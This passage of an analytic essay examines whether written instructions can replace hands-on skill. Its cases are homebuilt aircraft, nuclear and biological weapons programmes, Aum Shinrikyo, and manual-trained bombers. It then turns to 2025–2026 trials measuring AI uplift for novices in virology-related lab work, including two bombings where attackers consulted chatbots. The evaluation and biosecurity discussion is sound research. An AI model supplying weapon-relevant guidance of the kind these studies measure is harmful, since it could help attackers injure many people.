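(1 − p)^40

Only about 1.5 percent of faults that occur once in ten hours on average will go undetected through the test period, compared with 92 percent of those that occur once in 500 hours. Longer testing is therefore a slow way to find rare faults, and the builder usually has to find them by inspection or by deliberately testing the part.

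The Australian Transport Safety Bureau identified a design fault, such as poor cooling or an unsuitable component, in seven amateur-built accidents with a loss of engine power. Two happened in the first three hours, and the other five happened after at least 100 hours.

Structural errors are especially hard to find by flying the aircraft because their first sign may be an accident. In 2019 the wing of an AirCam, a twin-engine kit aircraft, folded on take-off. A weak joint can carry ordinary loads without any change the pilot would feel, and skin or fabric may cover it by the time an official sees the aircraft. Until 1990, the FAA required an inspection before the builder closed up the structure. Canada still required one when the NTSB wrote its study.

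Other errors can be found easily before the aircraft flies. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2012), a letter to the FAA, lists fuel-system faults behind engine failures in the first few hours of flight. Builders had installed fuel lines incorrectly, crimped the vent lines or left leaks, and one fuel system could not supply enough pressure to keep the engine running. The NTSB concluded that a functional ground test of the fuel system could have revealed such problems, and it asked the FAA to require builders to do one and report the result, as Canadian builders already had to.

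In one of the 2011 accidents, an RV-10 had flown for about four hours when the pilot noticed low fuel pressure. He switched on a second pump, which returned the reading to normal but did not fix the fault, a loose fitting on the fuel line. As he neared the airport, he smelled smoke and saw flames in front of his right foot. He put the fire out and landed in a pasture.

These errors would have taken different things to prevent. Tightening a fitting requires little manual skill, and a checklist could remind the builder to check it. Judging whether a bypass is large enough takes engineering knowledge or a proper test. Better instructions could help with both if the builder follows them and notices when the result is wrong. Builders often miss their own mistakes because they tend to see what they meant to do. Flying's *Maiden Flights in Homebuilt Aircraft* recommends that critical, independent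 people check the aircraft, and that a builder be willing to let a more current or experienced pilot make the first flight. It also warns against inviting a crowd, because spectators make it harder to cancel the flight.

### Who helps the builders

Most builders in the survey had help. The NTSB's charts list more answers than there were builders, so the agency seems to have counted each mention of a helper. If each builder could name each kind of helper once, about 54 percent of kit builders had help from other builders, half from the kit maker, 46 percent from technical counsellors (the EAA's experienced volunteers) and about a third from professional mechanics. People who worked from plans had help more often from other builders (about 59 percent) and less often from counsellors (36 percent) or a kit maker (a tenth).

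Before buying the kit, 56 percent of kit builders had also received a demonstration flight, and 32 percent of plans builders had received one before starting their project. Like the physicists who visited a working laser, these builders did not have to rely on the drawings alone for an idea of the finished machine.

The builders whose aircraft crashed seem to have had less help. Investigators recorded help from technical counsellors for about 14 percent of the 102 owner-builders, and found that only 24 percent had anyone inspect their work during the build. In the survey, counsellors alone had inspected the work of about 45 percent of kit builders. The difference could mean that inspection prevents accidents, or that careful people ask for inspections. Missing records could also explain part of it, since investigators had limited information about the builds and could not interview pilots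 who had died.

The NTSB found a similar difference in training. Of the survey respondents who had finished an aircraft and answered the question, 58 percent had trained for the new type before its first flight. Among the 227 accident pilots, investigators found evidence of a training requirement for only 19, or 8 percent. The NTSB concluded that pilots who skipped such training were probably overrepresented in the accidents.

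But having trained differs from having been required to train, so a fairer comparison uses requirements for both groups. Insurers required training for 37 percent of the kit builders in the survey, 15 percent of the plans builders and 3 percent of those with their own designs, or about 32 percent overall. For owner-builders in accidents, the figure was 9 of 102, or about 9 percent. The gap is smaller than the NTSB's but still large, and missing records could again account for some of it. Suitable training was also hard to get, because few instructors had the right aircraft and owners needed special permission from the FAA to charge for teaching in one.

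Among plans builders, 37 percent had trained before the first flight, compared with 64 percent of kit builders. Some of a kit's advantage therefore comes from the people around it. The builder of a popular kit can call the manufacturer, talk to other owners with the same problem, and perhaps find an instructor who already flies one.

About a quarter of the 102 owner-builders in the 2011 accidents said they had built without any assistance. The study gives no matching figure for builders who did not crash, so nobody can calculate from it how much more dangerous building alone is. Even those who worked alone were usually qualified pilots, and nearly all had to show the finished aircraft to an inspector before flying it. The accident record mostly covers people who had instructions, experienced advisers and an official check, so it probably overstates how well someone could do with the instructions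 alone.

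## Weapons programmes and attackers who worked from documents

Weapon builders face the same gap between instructions and a working machine as builders of aircraft or lasers. In the best-documented cases, this gap delayed well-funded governments by years but seldom stopped them. Small groups are less well documented, and their results are more mixed. One wealthy cult failed at biological weapons but killed people with chemical ones, and lone attackers have built bombs that worked.

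### Copying the first atomic bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article that nuclear weapons depend so much on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability to make them. MacKenzie sets out the evidence in *Knowing Machines*, drawing on the histories of national programmes and interviews with American weapons designers.

The physicists who started the American atomic bomb project greatly underestimated the work it would take. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had about 3,000 people. Some of this growth came from a decision to move extra work to Los Alamos, but much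 came from engineering tasks that had looked simple beforehand.

Later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and some had detailed descriptions of one. They still took longer.

| Programme | Start to first test | What it had from an earlier programme | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | Nothing | About 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A stolen diagram and description | Many times the 70 people first requested for the design centre |
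| Britain | 1947–1952 | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos | More than 1,000 on the weapon itself |
| France | 1955–1960 | No known design | More than 750 in 1957, and three times as many two years later |
| China | About 1955–1964 | Soviet training and fragments of data | Several hundred thousand in the whole effort |

The staff figures count different things, so they indicate only the scale. The Soviet case comes closest to a test of written instructions. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, passed on a description of the American bomb in 1945, and the Soviet team decided to copy it because that seemed safer than using its own design. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, said the information did not substantially reduce the number of experiments. His scientists had little experience of production, and in 1948 the government had to send in a senior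 mechanical engineer.

Britain had people who had worked at Los Alamos as well as documents, but each had seen only part of the work there. They could list the bomb's components clearly but did not know how to make some of them. The programme also struggled because other government bodies were reluctant to release qualified staff and Britain had less money for producing the nuclear material.

American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb that had already worked, and that Pakistan still needed several years to build one. One official reportedly said that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

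We can't work out from these dates how long the unwritten part takes to learn. Each country also had to produce its nuclear material, which usually took far more people and money than designing the weapon, and nobody knows how long the design would have taken if the material had been available from the start. Some governments were in more of a hurry than others. MacKenzie accepts both points and declines to estimate the time needed.

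He also acknowledges, against his own argument, that when he wrote in the mid-1990s, every later country's first test seemed to have succeeded. (North Korea's first test, in 2006, was much weaker than planned.) The clearest early failures were at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952 and whose staff had access to what Los Alamos knew. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no success until March 1955. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis attributes this partly to missing skill. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures are better evidence of the difficulty of a new design than of the difficulty of following an old one. Livermore could also draw on the national stock of nuclear material, whereas a country with barely enough for one test had strong reason to keep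 checking until it was nearly certain of success.

Most of the later nuclear powers moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the United States did. The United States took seven years between its first test of each, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight. MacKenzie suggests that tacit knowledge matters less for this step. Another reason may be that the Americans had seriously doubted whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, while the others knew that it was.

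Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably doesn't stop it. He reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that the country had only 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War. They worked on sophisticated weapons, however, and MacKenzie warns that their experience may not apply to simpler ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi add in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that their research doesn't rule out somebody building a crude device reasonably quickly by taking short cuts.

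### Three physicists and a design on paper

Designing a weapon on paper takes far fewer people than building it. In 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country with limited resources could design a nuclear weapon from open literature. The laboratory gave the task to two recent physics PhDs, and a third later replaced one of them (National Security Archive, 2025). Livermore expected the work to take a year, but the team finished in the spring of 1967, after about three person-years. James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, then told them that their bomb would have produced an explosion comparable to the one at Hiroshima.

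The historian Alex Wellerstein was less certain in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), because government censors had removed the passages that would settle whether the design was sound. The version released in 2025 still lacks the conclusions on that point. If Frank was right, three people passed the first of the five stages without secret information. But Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.

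Nobody built their bomb, so the experiment did not test the later stages. The report assumed that the imaginary country would have the factories and workshops to build it. Running the plants that made the nuclear material would alone have required several hundred salaried staff.

The laboratory took unusual care to keep tacit knowledge out. The physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody would give anything away through a facial expression. Los Alamos had relied on face-to-face contact, and builders of lasers and aircraft still do.

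### Small teams and centrifuges

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues that governments rely too much on the difficulty of the technology to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for power stations or weapons, and concluded that nearly all states can now develop a basic type without foreign help. He drew on histories of national programmes and formerly secret American and British government studies. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

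His staffing figures are far smaller than those in the table. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, according to a passage quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help.

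If more than a dozen countries each learned the necessary skills from scratch, those skills can't be very rare, which is good evidence that such work doesn't require a huge, elite organisation. Kemp adds that older cases may mislead because engineering tools that were state of the art in the 1950s later became ordinary. He thinks the technological barrier had disappeared by the end of the 1980s. MacKenzie had raised the same possibility himself, since a programme can now buy machines for tasks that people once did by hand.

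Kemp's evidence is of limited use for judging what novices could do, because a few dozen government-funded technicians working under engineers for years are in a much better position than a stranger with a plan. Some of his evidence also comes from people who ran the programmes, who may have preferred to describe their achievements as their own. A centrifuge plant produces only the material for a weapon, so a country that has one still faces the work that took Khariton's team so long.

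Kemp and MacKenzie disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both describe teams that had to solve many practical problems on their own. Jenkins notes that export controls make states spend time on troubleshooting by forcing them to develop the technology at home. Kemp argues that a modest team can usually finish that troubleshooting, while MacKenzie argues that no document lets a team skip it.

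### Iraq and Libya

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which apparently began in the mid-1970s, bought much of what earlier programmes had to make. It had plenty of money, a relatively large technical workforce and a thorough collection of the open literature, but by 1991 it still had no bomb. The inspectors who dismantled the programme after the Gulf War could study it in more detail than anyone had studied such a programme before. MacKenzie cites the judgement that its "Achilles heel" was a lack of skilled people.

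Other problems also slowed Iraq's programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which pushed the programme towards a harder way of producing its material. Foreign authorities intercepted some of its purchases. Kemp suspects that Iraq's political and bureaucratic institutions also held it back, since running a long research programme is itself a skill. Some weapons experts thought the programme was more ambitious than a first crude device required. With so many causes and only one case to study, nobody can say how much sooner a better-trained workforce would have succeeded.

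Libya tried to buy something closer to a kit. A. Q. Khan, who helped develop Pakistan's bomb, apparently promised it a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. The full system doesn't seem to have arrived, and Dennis could not see who in Libya would have been able to use it. Kemp considers Libya the clearest case of a country limited by its own institutions. People who buy an aircraft kit can call the manufacturer when they get stuck, but a smuggler is unlikely to provide that kind of support.

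### A material its own makers could not remake

In the 2000s, the United States struggled to remake Fogbank, a classified material that it needed to refurbish an ageing nuclear warhead and had last made in the 1980s. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how to make the material. Almost everyone with experience of producing it had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, and the refurbishment fell at least a year behind.

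The auditors' account of Fogbank only partly supports the common claim that the case proves documents can't replace experienced workers, because missing records were half of the problem. A later account from Los Alamos is stronger evidence. Workers recreated the old process and still got an unsatisfactory product, because the process had depended on something its original operators had never known about. Better records from the 1980s might not have mentioned it. This is the kind of unrecognised knowledge that Collins described.

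The workers eventually succeeded. They had money, expert analysts and surviving samples to compare with their own, so they could tell when a batch was wrong. An outsider with only the written process would have had nothing to compare a batch with.

### Biological weapons and the organisations that made them

Biology may depend on tacit knowledge more than engineering does, because living things react to small differences in how people handle them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in weapons proliferation at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists and studied the archives. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), the resulting book, she concludes that a lack of specialised knowledge is the greatest obstacle to making such weapons. In her chapter titles, she describes the two largest programmes, the American one as an "operational failure" and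 the Soviet one as "failed integration".

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is as much about organisations as about practical skill. Scientists learn practical skills from colleagues, so a programme does better if people from different departments can talk to each other. Secrecy interferes with this. Her earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), reports that covert programmes suffer most, because hiding restricts how knowledge can spread. She found the same problems in small programmes, including South Africa's, as in large ones.

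Unlike aircraft builders and the laser physicists, a secret team can rarely ask outsiders who already have a working machine. Even within the team, secrecy rules may stop members from discussing a problem with the colleague who knows the answer.

But if secrecy and poor management caused much of the failure, a lack of skill caused less of it than the word "knowledge" suggests. A better-run programme with the same scientists might have succeeded. The American and Soviet scientists also worked decades ago, and their methods have since become much easier. Nature reported in 2014 on an article by James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, who argue that practical knowledge in the life sciences is becoming explicit as scientists share more of it. Even so, they thought a lack of tacit knowledge might limit unskilled attackers. Many people had tried to make the poison ricin, probably from internet recipes,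 and most had failed to turn it into an effective weapon.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make both biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. Its biological efforts failed, but its chemical attacks killed people, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Comparing the two efforts is unusually informative because the cult had the same leader and the same need for secrecy in both.

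Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult that took several years. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it as *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). His team interviewed key cult members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. When the study came out, Danzig said that biologists "need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". But he thought people with the right training could follow a recipe for chemical weapons, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

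Danzig limited his claim about following the chemical recipe to people with suitable training, and the cult had recruited such people. A chemist brings years of general laboratory habits to a new procedure, so the barrier in chemistry may be high for a novice but low for many professionals.

One cult's record isn't enough to show how much harder biology is than chemistry in general, because its biological team may have been weaker than its chemical team, or less lucky. Philipp Bleek, an expert on weapons proliferation, points out in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failure did not deter the cult. The centrifuge programmes and Livermore show how far a patient team can get by trial and error. A group with money and fanatical members may persist longer than a hobbyist would, and every failed attempt gives it some practice.

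### The case that biology no longer needs practised hands

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey disagree with the view that tacit knowledge protects the public from biological weapons. Their paper for RAND, an American research institute, argues that AI safety assessments underestimate the danger because they assume that an attacker needs hands-on experience. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, make the argument in three steps:

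1. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who had to carry out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and succeeded. He killed eight people with it in Oslo in 2011.
2. From this case, and from past efforts to document laboratory work with viruses, they draw up a list of what somebody needs to succeed at a technical project. They argue that a language model can put these things into words.
3. They discussed a laboratory task with three AI models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They chose the task as a test case for work with dangerous viruses, and judged that the models' guidance was accurate.

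They conclude that in 2024 models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon. Models have improved a great deal since, so the third step would presumably be easier to repeat today.

The Oslo case is a single success by one person working alone, which is enough to disprove any claim that such work is impossible without an organisation or a teacher. But it does not show how many others tried and failed, and Brent and McKelvey picked it because it succeeded. It also involved chemistry, the field in which Aum succeeded too. Someone who accepts Danzig's distinction could agree with their whole account of Oslo and still doubt that it applies to biology.

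Nobody carried out the laboratory task in the third step by following the models' advice, so the conversations show only that the models could produce a good plan, the first of the five stages. Whether a reader could carry out that plan depends on whether Brent and McKelvey are right in their second step that everything important can be put into words. A correct description of a healthy culture may help someone who can't tell whether a culture looks healthy a lot or hardly at all, and only hands-on trials can show which.

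The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, sees an immediate risk that language models will substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees in a podcast described by George Mason University (2024), arguing that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new kinds of expertise to solve. Her argument fits a laboratory instrument better than a chatbot, which users can at least ask to explain its mistakes.

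### Attackers who trained from manuals

Bomb-making manuals were available on the internet long before chatbots. In *Beyond the Internet*, the political scientist Michael Kenney (2010) examines how useful this material had been to Islamist militants. He separates abstract technical knowledge, which he calls techne, from mētis, the practical knowledge that people get from experience. He finds that the internet spreads techne well but mētis poorly, so it is an unreliable substitute for training camps and practice.

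The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, in which two brothers killed three people, may contradict Kenney. According to the indictment of the surviving brother, he had downloaded instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine. A year later, prosecutors argued in a court filing that the brothers would have had difficulty building their bombs without training or help from somebody else, but they did not identify a helper. The case supports Kenney if someone helped them, but otherwise it shows that two amateurs could build the bombs with a magazine.

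Kenney's argument is about what usually happens, so a few successes like this don't refute it. But his argument is not very reassuring when the people who fail do little harm and the few who succeed can kill many. Building a home-made bomb is also a much shorter and less demanding project than building an aircraft or a nuclear weapon. Kenney wrote before anyone could describe a failed attempt to a machine and get a tailored reply. Such replies might supply some of the mētis he describes, though the attacker would still get it only in words.

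### Which attempts become known

Researchers can study only the weapons projects they hear about. Successful projects tend to become known through a test or an attack, while a group that fails in private may leave no trace. Suppose that 100 groups try to build a weapon and five succeed. If every success becomes public but only a fifth of the failures do, the record will contain five successes and 19 failures. The success rate will then appear to be about 21 percent, when it is actually 5 percent.

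Arrests can distort the record the other way. A group arrested early counts as a failure, even if it would have succeeded a month later. Arrested groups may also be more careless than others, which would make attackers in general look less competent than they are.

Kemp told MIT News that most of the countries that developed centrifuges never went on to build weapons. They seemed satisfied to have the option, and many valued their economic and security ties with countries that opposed nuclear weapons. Counting these countries as failures would mistake a political choice for a lack of skill. Countries that gave up very early, before they had produced anything for a historian to study, are probably missing from both Kemp's survey and MacKenzie's table.

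Aum's attacks also led several American politicians and scholars to predict that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). About 25 years later, no attack had happened on the scale they feared. This is equally consistent with such weapons being hard to make and with hardly anybody having tried. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread biological weapons of the kind Aum attempted, which is far too few to estimate a success rate.

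### Two bombings in which the attacker had used a chatbot

Officials have described chatbot use in at least two American bombings in 2025. On 1 January a vehicle exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a serving US Army Special Forces soldier, had shot himself just beforehand, and seven other people had minor injuries. The county sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the system had given only information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

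The device went off, but investigators could not say at first whether it had done so as the soldier planned. He also had many years of military training, so he was not a novice. If OpenAI's description is right, the chatbot may have saved him some time searching, which would be a small uplift at most.

On 17 May a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four other people. According to court papers filed in June against an alleged accomplice, the bomber had consulted an AI chat program, and the two men had experimented together earlier in the year. He therefore seems to have had a partner and some practice as well as a chatbot. The papers don't establish whether the program gave him information he could not have found elsewhere, or whether he needed it.

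Both cases came to light because a bomb went off and investigators searched the attackers' devices. A chat log gives investigators a dated record of what someone asked, while talking to a friend or reading a library book may leave no record. The chatbot's part can therefore look larger than it was. People who asked a chatbot for similar help but got stuck or never began would not come to light unless the company reported them or the police found them for another reason.

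## What AI added in hands-on trials

A bomber's chat log can't establish whether he would have managed without the AI's answers. To test that, researchers have to give AI to some people, withhold it from similar people, and set both groups the same physical work. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, an American research non-profit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in biology, with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. AI did not increase the number who completed the most demanding sequence of tasks. It probably helped people get further through the individual tasks, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

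### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After everyone took a four-hour course on using AI, a statistician randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group.

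The five tasks were a harmless stand-in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks, in order, were cell culture, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that can't cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose a method, work out how to use the equipment, and pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as many times as they liked.

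Participants also couldn't ask other people for technical help. Staff gave only safety training, and software blocked email and messaging. Participants could read online forums but not post questions. Most aircraft builders, and all the physicists who learned to build the TEA laser, had more human help.

The AI group could use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The best models when the trial began included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before it ended. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals probably explain little of the result.

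The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and Active Site had registered its main measure in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, was one of the funders. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### Four finishers against five

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

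The trial was very imprecise because the tasks were much harder than its planners expected. The table compares the actual success rates with those the planners assumed when choosing the number of participants.

| Task | Assumed, internet | Assumed, AI | Actual, internet | Actual, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
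| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Because so few participants finished, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect, though decent evidence against a huge one.

Some novices were better at this kind of work than others, so those who finished did not succeed three times by luck alone. Nine people in the trial managed both DNA assembly and virus production, whereas about four would have if success at one had been unrelated to success at the other.

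The clearest sign that AI helped came from cell culture, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold. Among the 128 people who met the attendance standard, the success rates were 79.7 percent and 62.5 percent, a gap large enough to meet that threshold. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. But this was one of several comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the higher chance that at least one of them would appear significant by chance.

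The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that AI helps at all. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, although they had not planned the analysis beforehand and the interval includes the possibility that AI makes success somewhat less likely.

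They also divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. More people reached the step with AI than without it in every case except the last step of DNA assembly. This count overstates the evidence for AI's benefit, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, and an early lead tends to carry through. Allowing for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

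Partial progress in a trial may still matter outside it, because an attacker who has nearly succeeded after eight weeks can keep working, while a participant has to stop when the trial ends.

### Bad hands or bad advice

Low success rates in both groups seem to confirm that hands-on skill is a strong barrier. In support of this, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys some laboratory skills better than text does. Much of what it conveys would be what Collins calls ostensive knowledge, which the learner has to see or feel. However, the AI group divided its time among models from three companies, so AI as a whole may have helped it more than YouTube did.

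People who used AI more did not clearly do better. Some participants barely used the models, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens (pieces of words). Hong and colleagues could test for a link between AI use and success only in cell culture, where enough people succeeded, and found no statistically significant link. Their estimate suggested a benefit but was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Some people may also have used AI more because their experiments kept failing, which gave them more to ask about.

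About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have shown a model details that a beginner didn't know how to describe. The number of pictures participants uploaded didn't predict their success in cell culture.

As the weeks passed, people with AI came to think it was helping them less than they had expected, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

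Other details suggest that bad advice caused much of the trouble. In DNA assembly, participants had to choose the right pieces and supplies before starting any hands-on work, and the models often got these wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but arrived at the correct ones at about the same rate. Many participants evidently acted on a wrong answer without recognising it. Hong and colleagues think an expert could have caught such errors, or asked a better question, where a novice could not.

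Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those from mid-2025.

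The pattern across tasks fits their account. Of the core tasks, novices did best at cell culture, and AI most clearly helped them there. People had assumed that novices would struggle with it without a mentor, because it depends on careful handling and a trained eye. AI helped least with DNA assembly, where more depends on getting the plan right. If a lack of hands-on skill had been the main obstacle, we would expect something closer to the reverse.

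Hong and colleagues describe the success rate in cell culture as much higher than anticipated, though their own planning figure for the internet group, 53 percent, was almost exactly right. They must have been comparing the result with what biologists commonly believe. Their planning figures for the other two core tasks were far off.

This comparison between tasks is only suggestive, because some tasks opened later than others, participants chose what to work on, and nobody could try to produce the virus before succeeding at cell culture. Virus production was also hard for both groups, and we don't know how much of that was due to clumsiness. Still, part of what looked like a lack of skill was a failure at the first of the five stages, having a sound design. Better models can fix that even if people's hands-on skill stays the same.

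The trial was easier in some ways than working in secret. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so they mostly did not have to obtain parts and tools. For DNA assembly, the organisers also returned test results within a day, which made failed attempts much easier to detect. Nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. In other ways the trial was harder than real life, because participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home, and could not ask another person for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that AI could do.

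### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The actual figures were about 7 percent for the internet group and 5 percent for the AI group.

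| Forecasters | Internet group | AI group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| What happened | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts of how many novices would succeed, and may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the ratio of their forecast with AI to their forecast without it was the lowest of the three groups and close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. They seem to have expected novices to do quite well on their own and AI to add a little. With only 17 virologists, this could easily be chance.

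After seeing the results, most forecasters changed their minds about the danger only slightly or not at all. The median estimate of the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, the median rose to 0.7 percent. They evidently saw novices' laboratory skill as one of several relevant factors.

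They also predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent with 2030 models. They made these cautious predictions just after learning that they had been too optimistic about AI. If wrong advice held back the participants in 2025, 7 percent could be too low.

### The same models on paper

Models of the same generation looked far more impressive when people only had to answer questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one longer computing task each, with or without AI. The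 models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which Active Site's participants could also use.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

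It would be unfair to compare this directly with the pooled estimate of 1.4 from the laboratory. In cell culture, 55 percent of the internet group succeeded, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.8. A success rate of 5 percent leaves room for a twentyfold rise. Odds ratios don't have this ceiling, and the one for cell culture is

(0.688 / 0.312) / (0.553 / 0.447) ≈ 1.8

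This is still well below 4.16, even though AI did better on cell culture than on any other laboratory task. There is therefore a gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work, but it is smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

On one test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, while experts without AI scored 22 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

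In one set of problems, AI gave no advantage: participants with it scored 53 percent, and those without it scored 58 percent. This may be because everyone had received the published paper that explained the method, so nobody had to search for it. If so, the result illustrates how uplift depends on what people already have. But the organisers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer, so the test may be weak evidence.

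### Why answers improve more than execution

A model can complete a written task by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent and novices with AI scored 25 percent, so a novice could have done better by copying the model's answers. In a laboratory, the model can only describe movements that the person has to make.

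People can also get a result from AI without learning the skill behind it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a trial in which 69 children and teenagers learned programming over ten sessions, some with Codex, an early OpenAI model that writes code. The Codex group performed much better during the training, but did no better on a test without it immediately afterwards. That hardly matters to someone who only wants the program, but it matters a lot to someone who needs the skill themselves.

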